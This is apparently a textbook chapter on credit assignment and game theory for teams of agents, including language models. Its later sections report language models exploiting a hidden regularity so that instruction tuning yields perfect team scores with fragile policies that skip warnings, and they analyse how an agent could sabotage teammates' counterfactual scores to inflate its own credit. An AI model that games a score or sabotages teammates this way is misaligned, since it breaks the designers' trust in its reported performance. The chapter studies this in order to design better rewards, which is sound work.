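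$$\frac{0.84 + 3.78 + 17.01}{3} = 7.21$$

The three values add up to 21.63, which is the team's expected output of 21.87 minus the 0.24 expected if nobody worked. Shapley values always add up this way, a property economists call efficiency (a different meaning from efficient effort). They also give equal credit to agents who contribute equally in every combination, and none to an agent who never changes the result.

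To use the rule as a payoff, we compute it for the agents that are working and give the others nothing. The table compares what an agent gains by working under each rule, before subtracting the cost of 1 for working.

| Others who work | AND, equal shares | AND, difference | AND, Shapley | OR, equal shares | OR, difference | OR, Shapley |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.28 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 4.48 | 13.44 | 13.44 |
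| 1 | 1.26 | 3.78 | 2.31 | 0.56 | 1.68 | 7.56 |
| 2 | 5.67 | 17.01 | 7.21 | 0.07 | 0.21 | 5.11 |

Under AND, all three rules lead to the same pure equilibria, where either everyone works or nobody does. Under OR, equal shares support one worker, difference rewards support two, and Shapley values make all three work. The third worker adds only 0.21 to the output but earns 5.11, because it would have come first in some of the orders that the Shapley value averages over. Output minus costs is 26.97 with three workers and 27.76 with two.

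Many people find the Shapley rule a fair way to divide a given result, but it rewards each agent for its average contribution, while good incentives depend on what an agent contributes given what the others are actually doing. The rule also takes a lot of computation, since a team of 10 has 1,024 possible combinations of members. Difference rewards for the same team require only the actual result and one counterfactual for each agent.

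### Charging agents for harm

Economists reached a rule much like the difference reward by asking what an agent should pay for the harm it does to others. Arthur Pigou proposed taxing such harm, so that a polluter's payoff includes the damage the pollution causes. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) applies this approach to learning agents.

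Suppose each of the two cars is charged for the loss it causes the other by not staying at home. Its payoff after the charge is then exactly its difference reward, with staying at home as the default and the sum of the cars' payoffs before the charge as the team's result. If both take the autobahn, each makes the other 3 worse off, so each ends up with 3 − 3 = 0. A car that moves to the beachfront harms nobody and gets 2. If both are on the beachfront, each ends up with 0 − 2 = −2. The cars therefore take different routes in both pure equilibria, and average 4.

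Setting a Pigouvian tax requires the power to collect it and fairly accurate knowledge of the harm. A Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism gets the information from the agents. Each agent reports how much it values every alternative, and the mechanism picks the alternative with the highest total. Under the usual payment rule, agent $i$ pays the best total the others could have had without it minus the total they actually get. Its payoff is then the total value for everyone minus a term it can't influence. This again has the form of a difference reward, so reporting truthfully is always a best response.

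Suppose one passenger would pay 4 to take the autobahn instead of the beachfront, and the other would pay 40. The second passenger gets the autobahn and pays 4, the amount the first loses by not getting it. With only these two routes, this is a second-price auction. It also measures both passengers' values in money, so their payoffs can be added.

People may lie about their values, so mechanisms for people need to give them a reason to be honest. Wolpert and Tumer point out that designers of artificial agents don't need such incentives, because they can write the agents' private utilities themselves. This no longer holds when different owners bring their own agents.

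### Training teams of language models

Developers often train language models by reinforcement, which makes a model's better-rewarded attempts at tasks more likely. When several models work as a team, the simplest approach is to give every member the same reward, based on whether the final answer is right. Several methods from 2026 replace or supplement this shared reward with a counterfactual.

Li, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration*, train pairs of models on mathematics problems. A "Thinker" writes out reasoning, and a "Solver" reads it and gives the answer. Their method, CCPO, also has the Solver answer alone, and credits the Thinker with the team's score minus the Solver's solo score. This is a difference reward in which the Thinker's default action is to send no message. A Thinker whose message didn't change the score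 gets no credit, whereas a shared reward would reinforce that message whenever the Solver was right anyway. Removing the Solver would leave no answer to score, so its reward instead blends the team and solo results.

With the same training algorithm, CCPO beat a shared reward on the MATH500 benchmark by 1.0 to 2.2 percentage points for all four base models. These gains are small, and each score comes from a single training run on 500 problems, so random variation in the choice of problems alone gives each score a standard error of about 2 points. The results on other tests are mixed. On a set of 40 competition problems, three models gained between 10 and 15 points and the fourth lost 12.5. Li and colleagues also didn't match the computing budgets, although CCPO has to generate and check extra answers.

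*Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026) presents SHARP, a method for larger teams in which a planner splits a question into subtasks and workers search the web or run code. All the roles use the same model with different instructions. Each agent's reward combines the team's score, a credit for its contribution and a small bonus for valid tool use. A worker's credit is the team's score minus the score the team gets when that worker's contribution is masked. The planner's credit is a scaled average of its workers' credits, with negative credits counted as zero.

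The S in SHARP stands for Shapley, but a worker's credit is a difference reward, which counts only the case where the worker joins last. The two measures differ when workers' contributions overlap. In the OR job with everyone working, the difference reward would be 0.21, while the Shapley value would be 5.11.

SHARP averages 32.56 across four question-answering benchmarks, a relative gain of about 6% over the 30.81 of MATPO, the best competing method, which gives every agent the same reward. The headline gain of 14.05% is measured against the average of four multi-agent systems, one of which was untrained. Crediting both the planner and the workers seems to matter. On the benchmark that supplied the training questions, accuracy was 47.00% without the credits, 47.60% with credit for the planner only, 48.00% with credit for the workers only and 50.76% with both.

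Computing the credits nearly doubles the training time, from about 684 to 1,345 seconds per batch. In return, the trained team is more economical, using about 8,300 tokens per question instead of 9,100. (A token is a short piece of text.)

SHARP also reduced the share of calls to workers that turned a right answer into a wrong one, from 5.48% to 4.40%, and raised the share that helped from 11.03% to 12.96%. The remaining calls, more than 80%, made no difference. Some of these were presumably wasted. But if two workers find the same fact and the team needs it, masking either one alone changes nothing, so both calls count as neutral.

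A credit rule also carries any errors in the team's score into the individual credits. One of the "harmful" calls came from a question about which party held the governorship of Virginia in 1781. A worker correctly reported that formal parties didn't yet exist, and the team answered accordingly. Without the worker, the team guessed "Democratic-Republican", which the benchmark accepted, so the worker got negative credit for being right.

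### Replaying the run

Removing an agent can put its teammates in a situation they never normally face, such as receiving an empty message where they expect a plan. *The Trace Is the State* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by replacing a message instead of deleting it. Its method, C3, returns to the point before an agent wrote a message and has the same agent write several alternatives. The rest of the team then finishes the task from each one, often more than once. A message's credit is its average final score minus the average for the other alternatives. This is much like COMA, except that C3 runs the alternatives instead of predicting their results.

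The method is unbiased if the recorded text contains everything that affects what happens next, or if the replay redraws any missing random events from the right probabilities. Chen and colleagues prove that deleting an agent's message can bias that agent's credit, and that more runs don't reduce this bias. The bias is the same for every message the agent could have sent at that point, so it doesn't affect how those messages rank, just as the choice of default doesn't affect how a difference reward ranks an agent's actions. But it does distort comparisons between agents.

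In tests that limited answers to 512 tokens, a two-model team trained on mathematics with C3 averaged 82.8% on MATH500 over five training runs. The average was 74.5% for a method with a shared score and 69.3% for one that trains a separate model to predict values. On an easier set of problems, C3 and the shared score tied at 93.4%. C3's advantage was smaller with a limit of 2,048 tokens and one training run per method. Across four benchmarks, C3 improved on the untrained team by 2.26 points, while the prediction method improved on it by 1.17.

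C3 also used 37% fewer training tokens than the prediction method. It reuses everything the team wrote before the replaced message, so a two-model team needs 10 messages instead of 16 to produce eight complete answers. This saving comes from a team of only two models. Exact credit takes more computation as the team grows, because each additional agent whose messages need credit requires more alternatives and more continuations.

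The credits also become less reliable in longer chains. Chen and colleagues tested this by splitting the continuations for each message into two halves and checking whether both halves ranked the alternatives the same way. The rank correlation for the first agent's messages was 0.64 in a chain of two agents, 0.15 in a chain of five and 0.01 in a chain of ten. The noise in the credits roughly doubled between the shortest and longest chains, but the correlation fell mainly because the true differences between the alternatives almost vanished. The first of ten agents rarely decides the result, so it learns almost nothing from even an unbiased estimate of its contribution at this budget.

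Replay also fails when the record omits something important. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) proves that even the sign of an action's credit may then be impossible to determine. Suppose an agent always does A when a hidden switch is on and B when it is off, and the team always succeeds. A might work in either position while B fails with the switch on, or B might work in either position while A fails with the switch off. The records are the same in both cases, but A is the better action in the first and B in the second. A replay that restores the text but not the switch can't reliably distinguish the two cases. This is a practical concern for agents that use websites or other outside systems.

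### Does Shapley credit stop free-riding and sabotage?

Yang, Mallick and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?*, propose training teams of language models with full Shapley values. They argue that this prevents free-riding, that an agent who duplicates a colleague's work receives almost nothing, and that sabotage doesn't benefit the saboteur because it shrinks the total to be divided. The proposal is theoretical, with no experiments, but we can test the claims on small examples.

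The Shapley value improves on equal shares because an agent who does nothing gets nothing, but it doesn't ensure that agents make the efforts the team needs. Suppose working costs one agent in the AND job 10 and the other two 1 each. The team does best if all three work, with an expected output of 21.87 and total costs of 12. But the agent with the high cost would earn a Shapley value of only 7.21, so it shirks, and expected output falls to 4.86. A difference reward of 17.01 would have kept it working.

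Shapley values reward duplicated work. If either of two agents can complete a job worth 1 and both do it, each comes first in half of the possible orders, so each receives 1/2. With ten such agents, each receives 1/10, although nine of them could have skipped the work. A difference reward gives all the duplicating agents nothing, even though the team needs one of them to do the job. If they all respond by stopping at the same time, the job doesn't get done.

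Whether an agent gains from sabotage depends on how the counterfactuals account for it. Suppose agents 1 and 2 work in the OR job while agent 3 shirks. Expected output is 29.76, and the two workers earn 7.56 each. If agent 1 secretly breaks agent 2's tools, so agent 2's subtask succeeds with probability 0.2 however hard agent 2 works, expected output falls to 28.08.

If the tools stay broken in every counterfactual, agent 2 appears to contribute nothing. Agent 1 gets all the credit, 13.44, which is nearly double its payoff without sabotage, even though the team's total shrank. If removing agent 1 from the team also repairs the tools, the calculation accounts for agent 2's ability to do the job alone. Agent 1's credit then drops to 6.72, so it gains nothing from sabotage.

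Yang and colleagues would rerun the team from the removed agent's first turn, which undoes any damage the agent did during that run but not damage from an earlier run, such as a corrupted file that the agents share. SHARP's masking preserves the other agents' interactions, so it could leave damage from the same run in place too. Difference rewards have the same weakness, because their proof requires that the subtracted term doesn't depend on the agent's own action. An agent that can lower its teammates' counterfactual score can raise its own reward without helping the team.

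## Writing down and estimating large payoff functions

The three-agent job has eight joint actions, and a full table gives each agent a payoff for each one, for a total of 24 numbers. Ten agents with three actions each have $3^{10}$ = 59,049 joint actions, so their table has 590,490 payoffs. An eleventh agent would triple the number of joint actions, and twenty agents would have about 3.5 billion. In general, $n$ agents with $m$ actions each need $n\,m^n$ numbers.

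The job's payoffs can be described with six numbers instead of 24 if the three agents are interchangeable. An agent's payoff then depends only on its own action and on how many of its colleagues work. It has two actions and can have zero, one or two working colleagues, which gives six payoffs. The earlier tables used this shortcut when they listed an agent's gain from working for each number of working colleagues. Other shortcuts rely on other assumptions, and any of these assumptions can be false.

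### Structures that shorten the table

In a symmetric game, all agents have the same actions and the same payoff function, and an agent's payoff depends only on its own action and how many other agents take each action. With ten agents and three actions, the other nine agents can divide among the actions in 55 ways for each action an agent might take, so 3 × 55 = 165 numbers describe the payoffs of all ten agents.

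If the agents aren't interchangeable, the short table can predict the wrong behaviour. Take the AND job at a value of 10 again, with the one agent whose cost of working is 10 instead of 1. A symmetric model might give all three agents the average cost of 4. Everyone working is then an equilibrium, because each agent's effort raises its expected reward by 5.67, which is more than the cost. In reality the agent with the high cost shirks, so the job succeeds with probability at most 0.162 instead of the predicted 0.729.

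Michael Kearns, Michael Littman and Satinder Singh introduced graphical games in *Graphical Models for Game Theory* (2001). A network connects the agents, and each agent's payoff depends only on its own action and those of its neighbours. *A Continuation Method for Nash Equilibria in Structured Games* (2011) gives the example of landowners along a road, who each care about what they build and what is built to the north, to the south and across the road. If ten agents have three actions and two neighbours each, every agent needs a table of 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 payoffs, or 270 in total. Any game can be written this way by connecting every agent to every other, but then each agent's table must list a payoff for every joint action.

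A polymatrix game allows every agent to affect every other, but only in pairs. Agent $i$'s payoff is a sum of separate payoffs from its dealings with each of the others:

$$u_i(a) = \sum_{j \ne i} u_{ij}(a_i, a_j)$$

Each agent has 9 pair tables with 9 entries each, so ten agents need 810 numbers. *Graphical Potential Games* (2015) uses the term "graphical polymatrix game" for a combination of the two ideas, in which agents have pair tables only with their neighbours. If each agent has two neighbours, the ten agents need 180 numbers.

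A polymatrix game, which sums payoffs over pairs of agents, can't represent the AND job. An agent gains 0.28 from working if both colleagues shirk and 1.26 if one works. In a polymatrix game, the second working colleague would add as much to this gain as the first, making it 2.24 when both work. The actual gain is 5.67. For the OR job, the same extrapolation gives −3.36 instead of 0.07, which would mean that a third worker makes the job more likely to fail.

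In a congestion game, which Robert Rosenthal defined in 1973, each action uses one or more resources, and the payoff from a resource depends only on how many agents use it. The two-car example is a congestion game, so we can fill in all eight payoffs in its table from four numbers, the payoff on each of the two roads when it has one car and when it has two. With ten agents and three actions that each use a different resource, 30 numbers are enough, one for each resource and each number of users from 1 to 10.

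Every congestion game has a potential function, and therefore a pure equilibrium. A modeller who wrongly assumes that a game is a congestion game will always predict that the drivers can settle into such an equilibrium. Sara, Dan and Dee, the three drivers whose game had a harmonic part, never settle, because Dan and Dee care about who else is on the road.

In an aggregative game, each player's payoff depends only on their own action and the total of the others' actions. The idea goes back to the economist Reinhard Selten in 1970. In a market where several firms sell the same product, each firm's profit depends on its own output and on the price, which depends on everyone's combined output. Public goods games are aggregative too. If each of ten players contributes 0, 1 or 2 units, the other nine contribute between 0 and 18 in total. Each player has three possible contributions and faces 19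 possible totals, so 57 numbers describe the game if all players have the same payoff function.

The total doesn't show how the contributions are spread. If three people carry a heavy table, efforts of 4, 4 and 4 have the same sum as efforts of 6, 6 and 0, but in the second case one corner stays on the floor. In a weak-link game like this, a model based on the sum would assign the same payoff to a success and a failure.

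| Structure | What it assumes | General count | Ten agents, three actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full table | Nothing | $n\,m^n$ | 590,490 |
| Polymatrix | Effects come in pairs and add up | $n(n-1)m^2$ | 810 |
| Graphical, $k$ neighbours | Only neighbours matter | $n\,m^{k+1}$ | 270 (with $k = 2$) |
| Symmetric | Only the numbers taking each action matter | $m\binom{n+m-2}{m-1}$ | 165 |
| Symmetric and aggregative | Only the total matters | Depends on the actions | 57 (actions 0, 1 and 2) |
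| Congestion, one resource per action | Only the number of users matters | $mn$ | 30 |

### Estimating payoffs by simulation

For trading programs or language models, nobody can work out the payoffs from the rules, so researchers run the agents and record what happens. *Empirical Game-Theoretic Analysis* (Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald, 2024) surveys more than twenty years of this method. The analyst chooses a few policies, simulates every combination of them many times and enters the average payoffs in a table. The table defines a small game in which each action is a whole policy. The analyst finds an equilibrium of this game, looks for a new policy that does better against that equilibrium, adds it to the list and repeats the process.

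Wellman and colleagues use a running example of a series of three auctions with three bidders. The highest bidder wins each item and pays her bid. Working out the best way to bid is hard, so they consider only bidders who offer a fixed fraction of what the next item would add to the value of the items they already have. With fractions of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7, there are 27 joint actions, but the game is symmetric, so ten combinations cover them all. They simulated each combination 10,000 times.

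If everyone bids 0.3 of the value, each bidder earns 51.5 on average. A bidder who switches to 0.5 earns 44.2 and one who switches to 0.7 earns 28.9, so everyone bidding 0.3 is an equilibrium, and it is the only pure one. In a later test, a bidder at 0.4 against two at 0.3 earned 50.5, still less than 51.5, so everyone bidding 0.3 remained an equilibrium. Interpolating between the results for 0.3 and 0.5 would have given 47.9, which is too low but leads to the same conclusion.

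In the five-bidder version of the same auctions, the low bids no longer form an equilibrium. Each bidder earns 37.6 if all bid 0.3, but a bidder who alone switches to 0.5 earns 39.2.

### What an estimated equilibrium guarantees

Simulated averages contain errors, but the $2\varepsilon$ bound for equilibria of a nearby potential game also holds for an estimated game. Write $\hat{u}_i$ for the estimated payoffs, and suppose that none differs from the true payoff by more than $\varepsilon$. Let $\sigma$ be an equilibrium of the estimated game, possibly randomised. For any other policy $a_i'$ on the list,

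$$u_i(a_i', \sigma_{-i}) \ \le\ \hat{u}_i(a_i', \sigma_{-i}) + \varepsilon \ \le\ \hat{u}_i(\sigma) + \varepsilon \ \le\ u_i(\sigma) + 2\varepsilon$$

The first and last steps use the limit on the errors, which also applies to averages over randomised policies. The middle step holds because $\sigma$ is an equilibrium of the estimated game. So no agent can truly gain more than $2\varepsilon$ by switching to another policy on the list, which makes $\sigma$ a $2\varepsilon$-equilibrium of the true game restricted to those policies. The bound can't be tighter in general. If an agent truly earns 50 and could earn 52, errors of 1 in opposite directions make both payoffs look like 51.

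A wide margin supports a stronger conclusion than the bound does. In the three-bidder auctions, the best deviation among the original fractions lowers a bidder's estimated payoff by 7.3. If every estimate is within 3.6 of the true payoff, that deviation also loses money in the true game.

The same argument applies to a graphical game that leaves out weak connections. Suppose seven of the nine other agents can each change an agent's payoff by at most 0.01. Together they can change it by at most 0.07, so a table that ignores them and uses the middle of the range is off by at most 0.035. If this holds for every agent, then in an equilibrium of the simplified game, nobody can gain more than 0.07 in the full game by changing strategy alone. The group's welfare has no similar bound, since Brown and colleagues showed that a series of tiny mistakes can ruin it.

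Keeping every estimate within $\varepsilon$ at the same time takes many simulations. For payoffs between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that about 1,760 runs for each division of the agents among the three actions are enough to estimate all 165 payoffs of the symmetric ten-agent game to within 0.05, with 95% confidence. There are 66 such divisions, so the whole table takes about 116,000 runs. Without symmetry, it would take about 200 million.

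These estimates cover only the policies on the list. In rock-paper-scissors with only rock and paper available, both players choosing paper is an equilibrium, but even if the payoffs are exactly right, a player who thinks of scissors will beat it every time. Adding scissors and solving the game again gives the equilibrium of the full game. Real strategy spaces are much larger, so the analyst repeats these steps, searching for a better policy each time, and stops when the search finds none, even if a better one exists. In a popular version called policy-space response oracles, the search consists of training a new policy by reinforcement learning against the current equilibrium. When training produces no improvement, the analyst can't tell whether there was none to find or the training failed.

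Researchers now build such tables for commercial AI systems. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) uses trained pricing policies as the actions. In *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026), players choose which of thirteen language models to deploy, and the payoffs come from about 80,100 simulated games. All thirteen models were released by early 2025, and the bound doesn't cover later models, which are untested policies.

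### Success rates with different partners

Each payoff in an empirical game belongs to a combination of policies. A success rate from a cooperative task does too, although benchmarks often attach it to a single agent. If $t(i, j)$ is the success rate of agent $i$ with partner $j$, then one number for agent $i$ has to be an average

$$\sum_j q_j\, t(i, j)$$

in which somebody has chosen the weights $q_j$. The simplest choice is self-play, which puts all the weight on a copy of the agent itself. This can be very misleading. In the matching game, a pair that has learned to go left together always succeeds, and so does a pair that has learned to go right. If we swap one member of each pair, both new pairs always fail.

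Researchers use cross-play, which pairs each agent with agents it didn't train with, and report the results in a table with one row and one column per agent. Melting Pot, which Joel Leibo and colleagues at DeepMind released in 2021, made this a standard test for reinforcement learning agents. Developers train a group of agents in a game, and the test then mixes them with unfamiliar background agents and scores only the developers' agents. The first version had more than 80 such test scenarios.

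In the card game Hanabi, where players see everyone's cards except their own, agents trained by reinforcement learning do far worse with unfamiliar partners than with copies of themselves. Language models don't always suffer as much. *Sparks of Cooperative Reasoning* (2026) put one Grok 3 Mini into teams of o4-mini. With copies of themselves, Grok 3 Mini averaged 14.9 points and o4-mini averaged 11.3. The mixed teams scored in between, though the comparison covers only these two models.

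The partner matters much more in a bomb-defusing game. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) had models play *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*. The Defuser sees the bomb, the Expert has the manual, and they can only solve the puzzles by exchanging messages. Five models played both roles, giving 25 pairings. Each pairing attempted the same 110 bombs, ten for each of eleven types of puzzle, with the clock stopped while the models wrote. The table gives the percentage of bombs defused.

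| Defuser | Sonnet 4.6 as Expert | Gemini 3 Flash as Expert | GPT-5.2 as Expert | InternVL 3.5 as Expert | Qwen3.5 as Expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 39.1 | 40.9 | 32.7 | 20.9 | 23.6 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 37.3 | 20.9 | 13.6 | 19.1 | 11.8 |
| GPT-5.2 | 36.4 | 33.6 | 38.2 | 22.7 | 22.7 |
| InternVL 3.5 | 10.9 | 6.4 | 6.4 | 12.7 | 8.2 |
| Qwen3.5 | 16.4 | 11.8 | 12.7 | 11.8 | 10.9 |

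With Sonnet as the Expert, the best Defuser is Sonnet, followed by Gemini and then GPT. With GPT as the Expert, the order is GPT, Sonnet, Gemini. A success rate near 38% from 110 bombs has a standard error of almost 5 points, so GPT and Sonnet could have switched places by chance. But Gemini's fall from 37.3% with Sonnet to 13.6% with GPT is about four standard errors, if we treat the bombs as independent. Gemini is level with GPT as a Defuser when Sonnet is the Expert, but 25 points behind when GPT is the Expert.

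We can split this table into own, partner and joint control, as we did with payoff tables. The Defuser accounts for 68% of the variance, the Expert for 15% and the particular combination for 17%. Sampling error alone would produce about two fifths of that 17%. So a strong Defuser usually does well, but its average depends on which Experts the researchers included. For example, Gemini averages 20.5% as a Defuser, but it would average 26.8% if the researchers added three more Experts that worked as well with it as Sonnet does.

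Parekh and colleagues suggest that some models' communication styles fit together better than others, but they leave this for later work because their samples were small. Davidson, Fourney and colleagues (2025) give some evidence on how such a fit could arise in *The Collaboration Gap*, which tested 32 models on small mazes. Models that solved the mazes alone often did much worse when they worked with a copy of themselves and each copy saw half of the map. In mixed pairs, the score depended on which model spoke first. OpenAI's o3 and the weaker GPT-4.1 mini scored 0.77 out of 1 when o3 spoke first and 0.62 when it spoke second. When o3 spoke first, it proposed a clear coordinate system that its partner adopted, but when it spoke second, it tended to imitate its partner's vaguer style.

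Tables of results for pairs also don't determine how larger groups do. Five models can fill six seats in 210 different ways if the order of the seats doesn't matter. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) tested the 55 groups with only one or two different models. In the game, six players pay into a common pool over ten rounds and may lose all their savings if the pool misses a target. The 1,500 games with two models covered all ten pairs, five ways of dividing the seats and three levels of risk.

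Groups of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite always reached the target because each player paid exactly its share. When one of the players was Qwen3-235B, the group reached it in only 11 of 30 games, since Qwen usually paid nothing in the last round. Groups made up only of Qwen almost always failed, but groups of five Qwen players and one Grok 4.20 succeeded in most games because Grok pays far too much.

Huynh and colleagues also used these payoffs to work out which model would spread if agents copied whoever earned more. If the whole population is one group of six, Qwen wins because it earns more than its groupmates by paying less. In a population of 30 that forms random groups, Gemini wins at moderate and high risk. The winner changes when the population reaches seven or eight agents, even though the five models and the payoff estimates stay the same.

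Some leaderboards reduce a cross-play table to one skill score per model, as *PieArena* (2026) does for negotiation. This assumes that a better agent is better against everyone. It would give rock, paper and scissors equal scores, even though the winner of every match-up between them is certain. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead summarises its table for six language models in several ways. One gives all partners equal weight, and another lets successful models become more common, so that agents increasingly meet strong partners.

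All of these tables pair programs with programs. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) points out that researchers have rarely tested whether cross-play rankings also hold with human partners. It describes a planned test in which 100 people will play alone and with each of four kinds of agent, so that each person's score with an agent can be compared with their score alone.

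## How language-model agents act when their payoff depends on others

In most experiments with language models in games, researchers state the payoffs in a prompt and record what the models choose. But a model may not be pursuing the stated payoff. Its training to be helpful and avoid harm can affect its choices more than the stated payoff does, and so can the many famous games and advice on how to play them in its training text. The experiments show how models behave under a stated payoff, but researchers still have to work out what the models were trying to achieve.

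In the OR version of the three-agent job, if one colleague is already working, a second agent that works lowers its own payoff but raises the group's. A model that works in this position may have miscalculated, or it may have calculated correctly and given its colleagues' payoffs more weight than its own. To tell these apart, an experiment has to check whether the model understands which action gives it the higher payoff, whether it takes that action, and whether it takes the action that is best for the group. The AND job with two colleagues working can't distinguish these explanations, because working is then best for both the agent and the group.

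### A game about paying to warn a partner

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) turns the problem behind Holmström's theorem, costly effort with a shared result, into a text game called the Dialogue Moral Hazard Game. Two agents each have a case with several options. Every option has a visible utility, and one option is secretly unsafe. In one example, the utilities are 13, 8, 6 and 2, and the first option is unsafe, so the right choice is the second. Only an agent's partner can look up which option in that agent's case is unsafe.

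The game has three decision stages. In the work stage, an agent either answers an easy question about visible information, which earns it 0.35, or makes a query, which lowers its payoff by 0.10 and reveals which option in its partner's case is unsafe. In the note stage, an agent that made a query can post an anonymous warning on a public board. In the final stage, both agents read the board and choose an option in their own case. An agent earns 0.15 for choosing correctly, and if both choose correctly, each earns another 0.50.

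Suppose that agents always pass on and use what they learn, and that an agent without a warning chooses wrongly. The payoffs are then:

| | Partner queries | Partner answers the question |
|---|---|---|
| Agent queries | 0.55, 0.55 | −0.10, 0.50 |
| Agent answers the question | 0.50, −0.10 | 0.35, 0.35 |

This is a stag hunt. Querying is the better choice only if the partner queries with a probability above 0.9, a higher threshold than the hunters' 0.75. If the query cost is between 0.15 and 0.30, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma in which querying is the cooperative action.

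### Following the payoff or helping anyway

In a simpler test, Malenfant replaced the partner with a script that always does its part. A query by the model then guarantees team success, and answering the question guarantees failure. The team's prize is worth 1 in total, and the model gets a share $\alpha$ of it. With a query cost of $k$, querying gives the model $0.15 + \alpha - k$ and answering gives it $0.35 + 0.15$, so querying pays when

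$$\alpha > 0.35 + k$$

At a cost of 0.10, the boundary is a share of 0.45. With a share of 0.40, the model gets 0.45 from querying and 0.50 from answering, even though the query wins the team a prize of 1.

Malenfant tested 67 combinations of cost and share, with 3,015 decisions per model, and asked each model separately which action gave it the higher payoff. The table shows the percentage of decisions in which each model queried, and the last column shows its accuracy on those questions. "Just below" and "just above" mean that the share was 0.05 below or above the boundary.

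| Model | All cases where querying loses | Just below | At the boundary | Just above | Understood the payoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | 68.9 | 100 | 100 |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra (Nvidia) | 0 | 0 | 2.7 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 46.3 | 14.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Muse Spark 1.1 (Meta) | 70.2 | 66.9 | 79.3 | 99.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 97.9 | 99.8 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

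Sol and Nemotron act to maximize the stated payoff. Fable almost always accepts a lower payoff to help its partner, and its written reasons acknowledge the loss. One reads, "I will not trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain."

Malenfant also estimated the share at which each model starts to query more than half the time. On average, this was 0.013 from the predicted boundary for Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron and 0.030 for Opus. Muse and Fable queried more than half the time in every combination, so they have no such point. The small error for Opus is misleading, because Opus queried in 14.8% of decisions just below the boundary but in about 59% of those farther below, where helping reduces its payoff more. An agent that followed its payoff but made occasional mistakes would query less often farther below the boundary. When Opus helped at a loss, it usually calculated the payoffs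 correctly but rejected the private gain because its partner would end up with an unsafe option.

The wording may have encouraged models to help. The game calls the bad option "unsafe", and the prompt instructs models to give a one-line rationale that includes a check of safety or format. Models might help less often if the same numbers described a losing lottery ticket. The rationale a model writes also may not be the real cause of its choice. But all five models had the same instructions, so the wording alone can't explain why Sol never helped at a loss and Fable nearly always did. The company that made the model can't explain the differences either, since Fable and Opus come from the same company and differ by more than 50 points.

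### The full game

In the full game, the model plays both parts and has to get through every stage. At the standard query cost of 0.10, Sol queried every time and its team always succeeded. Opus queried 90.0% of the time and had a success rate of 77.8%. Fable, the most generous model in the scripted test, queried only 26.7% of the time and never succeeded.

Fable's many formatting mistakes in this game don't explain why it queried so rarely. In the work stage, 97.8% of its moves were either queries or correct answers to the question, so it mostly chose the private reward. It may have mattered that a query in the scripted test always saved the partner from an unsafe choice. In the full game, a query helps only if the warning reaches the partner and the partner uses it.

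Sol changed in the other direction. It never queried at a loss in the scripted test, but in the full game it queried 77.8% of the time at a cost of 0.20 and 70.0% at 0.30, although from 0.15 upwards an agent gains by answering whatever its partner does. It nearly stopped only at 0.40, where it queried 4.4% of the time. This is much closer to how a team would choose than to how an agent maximising its own payoff would, because two agents who both query do better than two who both answer until the cost reaches 0.30.

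Malenfant also ran the full game with up to ten agents in a ring, where each can warn the next and all must choose correctly. With ten agents, Sol queried 96% of the time and the team succeeded in 68.9% of games, about what we would expect from ten independent agents who are each right 96% of the time ($0.96^{10}$ is about 0.66). By the stated payoffs, each copy of Sol was making a mistake, because querying has the higher expected payoff only if the probability that the other nine all query is above 0.9, and that probability is about 0.69 if they decide independently. Opus cut its queries from 90.0% with two agents to 14.7% with ten, which is the better choice when that probability is below 0.9, but its teams never succeeded with six or more agents.

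### A perfect team score without warnings

Developers often improve an agent by rewriting its instructions until its score rises. Malenfant did this with GEPA, a method in which the model reviews records of its own play and the scores, then proposes new instructions. For Muse, team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, and its query rate fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

Malenfant had deliberately made the highest-utility option unsafe in every case, without saying so in the prompts. Muse found this pattern, and all three sets of instructions that GEPA produced for it contain the same rule, to avoid the highest-utility option and take the next highest. Under the stated payoff, this rule earns more than mutual warning. An agent that uses it needs no warning, so it can also answer the question and earn 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00, while two agents who warn each other earn only 0.55 each.

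Malenfant then kept the instructions fixed and changed the regularity. Muse's success fell to 12.5% when the unsafe option no longer depended on utility, and to zero when the unsafe option was always the one with the lowest utility. With its original instructions, Muse succeeded 89.1% and 100% of the time in these two versions, so the games were still solvable.

The problem with scoring only results is even clearer with Opus. Three GEPA runs each produced a set of instructions that gave 100% team success. With one set, Opus always queried and kept succeeding when the regularity changed. With the other two, it almost never queried and failed as Muse did. Team success can't distinguish these policies, and the full payoff ranks the fragile ones higher because querying lowers it. Skipping queries is fine if the regularity holds wherever the agents will work. A designer who wanted agents to find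 and report hidden hazards would also have to measure queries and warnings.

### CREDIT

CREDIT, Malenfant's alternative, changes the training examples and how queries earn credit. It creates four versions of each scenario with identical visible text, varying whether each agent's unsafe option has the highest or second-highest utility. No rule based on the visible utilities can be right in all four. CREDIT then replays the game with the agent answering instead of querying, and compares the scores. The query's credit is the smallest difference across the four versions, or zero if that difference is negative. Apart from taking the minimum and replacing negative values with zero, this is a difference reward with answering as the default action.

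If both agents query and use each other's warnings, their average payoff is 0.55. If one agent answers the question instead, the average is 0.20 when its uninformed partner guesses wrong and 0.775 when the partner guesses right. The query is therefore worth 0.35 in the first case and −0.225 in the second. A worst-case rule gives it zero credit, and can do so even when the warning would usually be worth getting.

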